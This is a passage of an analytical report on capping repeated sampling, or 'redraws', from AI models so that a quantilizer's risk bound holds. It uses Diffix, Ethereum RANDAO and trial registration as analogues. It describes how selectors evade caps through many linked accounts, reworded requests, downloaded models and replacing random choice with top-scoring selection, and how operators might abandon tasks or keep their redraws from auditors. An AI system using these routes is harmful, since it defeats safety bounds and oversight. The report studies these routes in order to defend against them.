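### What linking accounts adds

A provider can shrink A by linking accounts that belong together. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has since built tools to detect coordinated activity and tightened checks on the educational, research and startup programs that people most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. The US agencies recommend stronger identity checks and monitoring for round-the-clock use without normal human variation. They also want providers to share signals, since a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each one.

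Detection and caps work best together. Suppose a provider recognizes and blocks 99% of a selector's 24,000 accounts before they draw anything. With a cap of ten draws per account, the remaining 240 accounts have 2,400 draws in total and a 21% chance of getting the 1-in-10,000 action. With a cap of one draw, the chance is 2.4%. With no cap, those accounts could keep drawing until the action appeared.

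Blocking an account after it has been active is less useful. If the provider blocks each account after 50 draws and the selector then replaces it, detection only limits each account to 50 draws, while the number of accounts, A, keeps growing. Anthropic says the resale networks replace banned accounts in this way, and that one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, mixing their traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

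Late detection still helps against distillation, because an incomplete training dataset is less useful. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But a selector who needs only one harmful output may already have it by the time the provider reacts. Redraws for one task may also be harder to spot than distillation, because 1,000 draws over 100 accounts are a tiny share of a large service's traffic.

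A provider that links accounts too readily will penalize innocent people. If 300 students paste the same homework question into a chatbot from the same university network, they may look like one selector with 300 accounts. Slowing new registrations is less intrusive. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommends this to organizations defending their own online services, along with rate limits on accounts and sessions. Slower registration delays a selector who wants extra accounts, but a patient one can still collect them.

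Some defenses against distillation would interfere with limits on redraws. The US agencies suggest varying the answers that suspected distillers receive, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. For a quantilizer with a fixed seed, varied answers are extra draws, and a secret switch to another model changes the distribution that the safety bound depends on. An operator would instead have to refuse the task openly or record the change for its auditors. The agencies do recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

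### Models that anyone can download

No provider can count draws from a model that runs on someone else's computer. The computer's owner can copy the model, run it offline, restart it and delete its records. Each company that hosts a downloadable model can limit its own customers, but nobody adds up the draws across companies, and the only limit on private use is the cost of the hardware. The owner can also defeat a quantilizer without redrawing, by replacing its random choice with a rule that always takes the top-scoring option.

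How well a central count protects therefore depends partly on how far downloadable models are behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a longer gap in cybersecurity.

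Uren (2026) wrote in June that freely available models had caught up with closed models. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described their cyber abilities as approaching those of closed models and noted that freely available models give attackers options outside monitored services. Epoch AI's later measurement supports Axios' more cautious description.

A cap may protect against some harmful tasks for less than the lag of three to seven months. For example, a cap on the newest closed model gives no protection against a harmful text that last year's downloadable model can already write.

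### Ordinary redraws and the operator as selector

Most people redraw for ordinary reasons, not to get around a safeguard. Chat products commonly have a button that regenerates an answer, and a user might click it because they dislike the tone of an email. Each click is a redraw, and the user chooses which answer to keep. A cap that counted only newly typed messages would not include these redraws.

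Software also retries requests automatically after errors, and not all of these retries are redraws. If the provider rejects a request because the customer has reached a rate limit, the model hasn't produced anything, so the next attempt is still the first draw. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, retrying after a spending or quota error doesn't restore access.

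A lost connection is harder to classify. If the model finished its answer before the connection failed, a retry creates a second draw. If nobody saw the first answer, nobody could have rejected it, so the retry doesn't raise the risk. But the operator can't tell a lost answer from one that the user read and disliked. It can avoid having to distinguish them by giving each request an identifier, storing the answer and resending it after a retry.

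Some products draw several answers to each request and return only one. A coding tool might attempt a repair four times and keep the version that passes the most tests, or a chat service might generate eight answers and show the one its scoring model rates highest. The operator makes this selection, and the user may not know that the other answers existed. If the chat service allows a user ten requests, the limit permits 80 draws, although it appears to permit ten.

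Published usage limits don't prevent a provider from drawing several answers and keeping the best one, because they restrict customers and not the provider's own sampling. The provider has to pay for the extra computation, but it may be willing to if better answers attract customers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add another round of selection. If the model provider keeps the best of four answers and the product company keeps the best of five such results, the user sees one answer chosen from 20 draws. Neither company would know the total unless they shared their counts.

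### The price of a strict cap

The first few redraws help most. If a user finds half of all answers acceptable, five draws leave a 3% chance of finding none. Raising the cap to ten draws reduces that chance to 0.1% but can double the risk from someone who keeps redrawing to get a harmful output. For routine tasks, a low cap therefore makes little difference to most users.

Hard tasks can require many draws. If only 5% of attempts at a difficult programming problem succeed, a user with ten draws fails 60% of the time, while one with 100 draws fails less than 1% of the time. A cap of ten would remove much of the benefit of AI for this work, even though the user may be able to recognize and reject a harmful program.

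A strict cap would also hinder safety testing. It would have made Jones and colleagues' study of rare failures impossible, because the study relied on repeated draws. An operator could exempt approved testers and keep their outputs away from any system that would act on those outputs, but it would then have to prevent anyone else from obtaining a tester's account.

Attackers can also exploit usage caps. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies have warned of "denial-of-tokens" attacks. The attacker uses up an organization's AI allowance or triggers its rate limits, often with automated prompts, so that legitimate users can't get through. The agencies suggest reserving capacity for cyber defense and slowing down routine work such as drafting emails when demand is high. Reserved capacity costs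 more. Agents use up any allowance faster because they reprocess earlier material at each step.

The drawbacks of a cap are hard to justify for ordinary text, because someone determined to keep drawing until they get the output they want can use other accounts or a downloaded model, so the cap mostly restricts honest users. The case for a strict cap is much stronger when a hosted agent can do something irreversible, such as sending money, and the operator has verified who its customers are. A bank could let an employee regenerate the wording of a payment letter as often as they like but allow the agent only one draw when it decides where the money goes.

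## Records of one-draw rules in other fields

People outside AI have used rules much like these defenses for years, and some had strong reasons to get around them. A commercial database returned the same random noise whenever an analyst repeated a question, which resembles a seed tied to a request. The Ethereum blockchain requires participants to commit to their random contributions in advance, which resembles a single-draw commitment. Before a trial begins, medical researchers publicly register what they will measure, which exposes selective reporting much as a log of discarded draws would. The evidence, none of which involves an AI system, consists of attacks on the database system, mathematical models of the blockchain, and two studies of published trials.

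### Repeatable noise in a database

Diffix was a commercial product that let analysts query confidential records without seeing them. The company Aircloak developed it with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. An analyst might ask how many men aged 37 live in a certain postal area, and Diffix would return the true number plus random noise. Unlike systems with a privacy budget, it allowed unlimited questions.

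Diffix generated noise from a seed, so an identical question always got identical noise. This prevented analysts from repeating a question and averaging the answers to remove the noise. With fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers to a question with three conditions would have reduced the standard deviation of the noise from about 2.4 people to 0.24, which is usually low enough to reveal the exact number.

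*Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes two kinds of noise. Static noise depends only on the text of a condition, such as "age = 37". Dynamic noise also depends on which people match the whole question. Diffix added one value of each kind for each condition. It also withheld answers about very small groups.

In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2019) exploited two weaknesses in this design. An analyst could ask the same question in many ways, for example by adding a condition that excluded nobody, and each version got new noise. The dynamic noise also carried information about the group, because its seed depended on who was in the group. By comparing answers to related questions, the researchers could infer a private yes-or-no fact about one person, such as whether a bank had accepted that person's credit application.

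They tested the attack on their own implementation of Diffix, with four datasets. The attacker already knew some facts about each person.

| Dataset | Facts known about each person | Private facts inferred correctly, as a share of all people tested |
|---|---|---|
| US census, smaller set | 10 | 87.0% |
| Credit card applications | 15 | 97.0% |
| US census, larger set | 40 | 91.6% |
| Simulated phone records | 6 | 91.3% |

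The attack worked equally well when the researchers replaced the private fact in the smaller census dataset with random values, so its success didn't come from guessing the private fact from the known ones.

The attack took a median of 304 questions per person. Another version needed at most 32 and was right 91.7% of the time, although it could target only 55% of people. Gadotti and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of questions would not have stopped the attack. A limit well below 32 might have, but it would have removed most of the usefulness of a product that promised unlimited questions.

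The developers had cited a favorable assessment by the French data protection authority and a certificate from the testing company TÜViT. In April 2018, Gadotti and colleagues showed them an earlier and weaker attack, which was right only 64% to 69% of the time on the same four datasets. The developers acknowledged it in a blog post but called it impractical because the conditions it needed were rare in the datasets they had analyzed. The researchers then built the stronger attack, which automatically checks whether its conditions hold.

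Aircloak also paid outsiders to find flaws. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) describes a successful attack on the actual product, carried out in a test environment as part of that program. The attack used a different method, which reconstructs private data from many noisy answers. Aircloak responded by restricting the functions analysts could use in their questions.

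*Specification for Diffix Cedar* describes a later version of Diffix with a fix for the attack by Gadotti and colleagues. For each column of data, the system lists up to 200 of the most common values, each shared by at least ten people. It rejects any question that excludes a value not on the list, because excluding a rare value may change only the noise. According to the specification, excluding a common value can also have no effect in a particular question, but an effective attack on this basis is essentially impossible.

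Gadotti and colleagues were less confident about Aircloak's planned patch, which was to remove conditions with little effect. In conference slides, they said that it left the core vulnerability in place and might introduce a new one. Their paper explains how such a filter can leak information. If the system always removes a condition that excludes 15-year-olds, an analyst learns that the database contains only adults. Another version, Diffix Dogwood, followed in 2021, and the bounty program continued.

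A seed computed from the text of an AI request has the same gap, because a reworded request gets a new draw. Aircloak narrowed the gap by restricting the queries analysts could make. This was possible because the queries were in SQL, a formal language in which a program can inspect each condition. An AI operator would have to recognize equivalent requests in ordinary language, which is harder.

In other ways, Diffix was easier to defeat than a quantilizer would be. Its noise hid a fixed true number, so each related answer could bring the analyst closer to that number. A quantilizer's draws don't hide a true value, and a reworded request only adds one more draw to the n/q bound. If each draw has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful action, the chance that 32 rewordings produce one is about 0.3%. Diffix also used private data to generate its seeds, which an AI operator doesn't need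 to do.

### Withheld contributions in Ethereum

Ethereum chooses at random who may add the next block of transactions to its public ledger. The participants, called validators, each deposit at least 32 units of Ethereum's currency as a stake. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch, and assigns one validator to each slot. That validator earns a reward for adding a block, so validators want as many slots as possible, especially when a block offers profitable trades.

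The validators produce the randomness themselves. Each block mixes a contribution into a shared value called RANDAO, which eth2book's *Part 2* compares to a deck of cards passed around a table and shuffled by each person. The value at the end of an epoch determines which validators get the slots two epochs later.

A validator can't choose its contribution, because it has to be the validator's digital signature on the epoch number, and only one signature is valid. The validator can only reveal that signature or skip its slot, and skipping leaves the shared value unchanged.

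This choice is valuable at the end of an epoch. Whoever controls the last slot knows the shared value so far and can compute the final result with and without their own contribution. Controlling the last two slots gives four possible results, since each contribution can be present or absent. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) explain in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* that control of the last k slots gives a choice of 2^k results, or 1,024 for ten slots. Slots before an honest validator's turn don't give this power, because nobody else can predict the honest validator's signature.

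The average gain is much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. A group with 20% of the total stake gets 6.4 slots per epoch on average. If it controls only the last slot of an epoch, it can choose between two random assignments, and the better one gives it about 7.7 slots on average. But skipping the slot forfeits a block, so the group gains only if skipping wins at least two more slots than revealing. Long runs of slots at the end of an epoch are also rare. Without manipulation, this group would control the last ten slots only about once in 120 years.

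*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates how much the best strategy gains under different reward rules. The middle columns of the table, which assume that all blocks are worth the same, closely match the 2024 results. The last column assumes that a run of five or more blocks earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, because such a run could let someone manipulate market prices. The researchers chose the bonus for illustration rather than estimating it from real data.

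| Share of stake | Share of blocks with the best manipulation | Gain over honest behavior | Gain if long runs earn a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 35% | 36.97% | 5.6% | 14% to 15% |

Attackers can do better if they also push out other validators' blocks. *Unpredictable RANDAO*, by banri, vita and Hiro, cites a 2025 study by Nagy and others, which found that this method lowers the stake needed to control half of all slots from 46.24% to 41.95%.

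The average gain is also a poor guide to the chances of someone who wants one particular slot. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* calculates that colluding validators who make up 33% of the total could secure a chosen slot 99.5% of the time. They would start several epochs early and use each favorable result to get good positions for the next manipulation. A selector who wants one harmful action from an AI system is closer to this case than to the average one.

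These studies calculate what validators could do and don't show that anyone has done it. Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, simulated past epochs and found that the staking service Lido could have had 16 slots in one of them, instead of the seven it got, by deliberately skipping slots two epochs earlier. Alpturer and colleagues note that missed slots are rare on Ethereum, so frequent withholding is unlikely. One skipped slot can look like an ordinary computer failure, but a validator that often skipped slots at the end of an epoch would attract suspicion.

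Penalties could make withholding unprofitable. Alpturer and colleagues modeled a fine for missing any of the last eight slots of an epoch. The fine is larger for later slots and rises with the number of misses. If κ is the basic fine, missing only the final slot costs 1.125κ, missing the last two costs 2.34κ, and missing all eight costs 9κ. A large enough κ makes honest behavior close to the best strategy, and they calculated how large it must be for stakes between 5% and 10%.

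Validators accidentally miss about 1% to 2% of their slots, so the fine also has to be tolerable for honest ones. Under this scheme, one accidental miss at a random point in the epoch costs only about 0.16κ on average. Longer epochs also reduce the gain from manipulation but don't eliminate it.

Other repairs stop validators from knowing the result when they decide whether to reveal or skip. A delay function is a calculation that takes a minimum time no matter how many computers work on it. If the final random value took an hour to compute, a validator with a 12-second slot would have to decide without knowing which choice was better. Banri and colleagues propose replacing each validator's signature with a joint signature from a committee, which requires more than two-thirds of the members. Someone who controlled the last k slots would then have k + 1 possible results instead of 2^k, or 11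 instead of 1,024 for ten slots.

An AI operator that abandons a registered task because it dislikes the draw acts much like a validator that withholds, but Ethereum's small average gains aren't much reassurance. A validator gives up a block each time it withholds and has to wait for a favorable position, while an AI operator might be able to abandon any task and restart it within seconds. Everyone on Ethereum can see a skipped slot, but outsiders would notice an abandoned AI task only if the registration were public. An AI operator does have one disadvantage as an attacker if its random values come from an outside beacon, because it can't combine several contributions to create 2^k choices and gets only one draw per registration to accept or abandon.

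### Registered outcomes in medical trials

A medical trial usually measures several outcomes, and each one is another chance to report success. Suppose a drug has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, the drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on each outcome, but a 40% chance on at least one. Readers who see only the successful outcome can't tell that the researchers had 20 to choose from.

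Clinical trial registration asks researchers to publicly record their primary outcome, the one that decides whether the treatment worked, before the trial begins. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers can still measure other outcomes, but anyone can look up which one they chose in advance as primary.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, two (8%) did.

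Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Many of the earlier trials were added to the registry only after their results came out, too late to prevent selection.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes, which is not far below the earlier rate.

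This is a before-and-after comparison, and registration wasn't the only thing that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that it caused the decline. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a visible benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Tougher comparison treatments don't explain the decline, because the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%.

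The outcomes that the trials measured also changed. About half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the condition of arteries, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or other serious events. Judging by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, this change doesn't explain the drop either. Among trials that counted deaths or serious events, roughly seven of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

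Registration helps only if someone compares the published results with the record. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They accepted any change that a paper declared, as the reporting guideline CONSORT allows. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction.

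The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes that researchers had specified in advance. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without labeling them as new. A discrepancy doesn't prove that researchers were hiding a bad result, and the COMPare team didn't judge motives. But in eight earlier studies that the team cites, switching outcomes favored statistically significant results in half the trials.

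Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guideline. But the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

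The two studies are compatible. Kaplan and Irvin found the drop from 57% to 8% in primary outcomes, in trials from a funder that strongly supported transparency and often helped run the research. The COMPare team looked at all outcomes in trials from many sources, and found that researchers followed their plans more closely for primary outcomes than for secondary ones. A record may therefore restrain people most on the results that others are most likely to check, though two studies of different trials are weak evidence for this.

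Checking a log of AI draws should take less work than checking trial outcomes, because a program could count the draws for each task. The COMPare team spent between one and seven hours on each trial, partly because papers and registry entries can describe the same outcome in different words. However, extra draws may help a selector more than extra outcomes do. A trial's outcomes come from the same patients and often rise and fall together, so 20 of them usually offer less chance of finding a favorable result than 20 independent draws.

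Trial registries are also public, so the COMPare team could check the journals without asking permission. An AI operator's log would probably be private, so only auditors with access could find the redraws. They would also need the power to respond, for example by suspending the system or rejecting its outputs. Otherwise, an operator could accurately record 40 draws for every task and still use the one it liked best.
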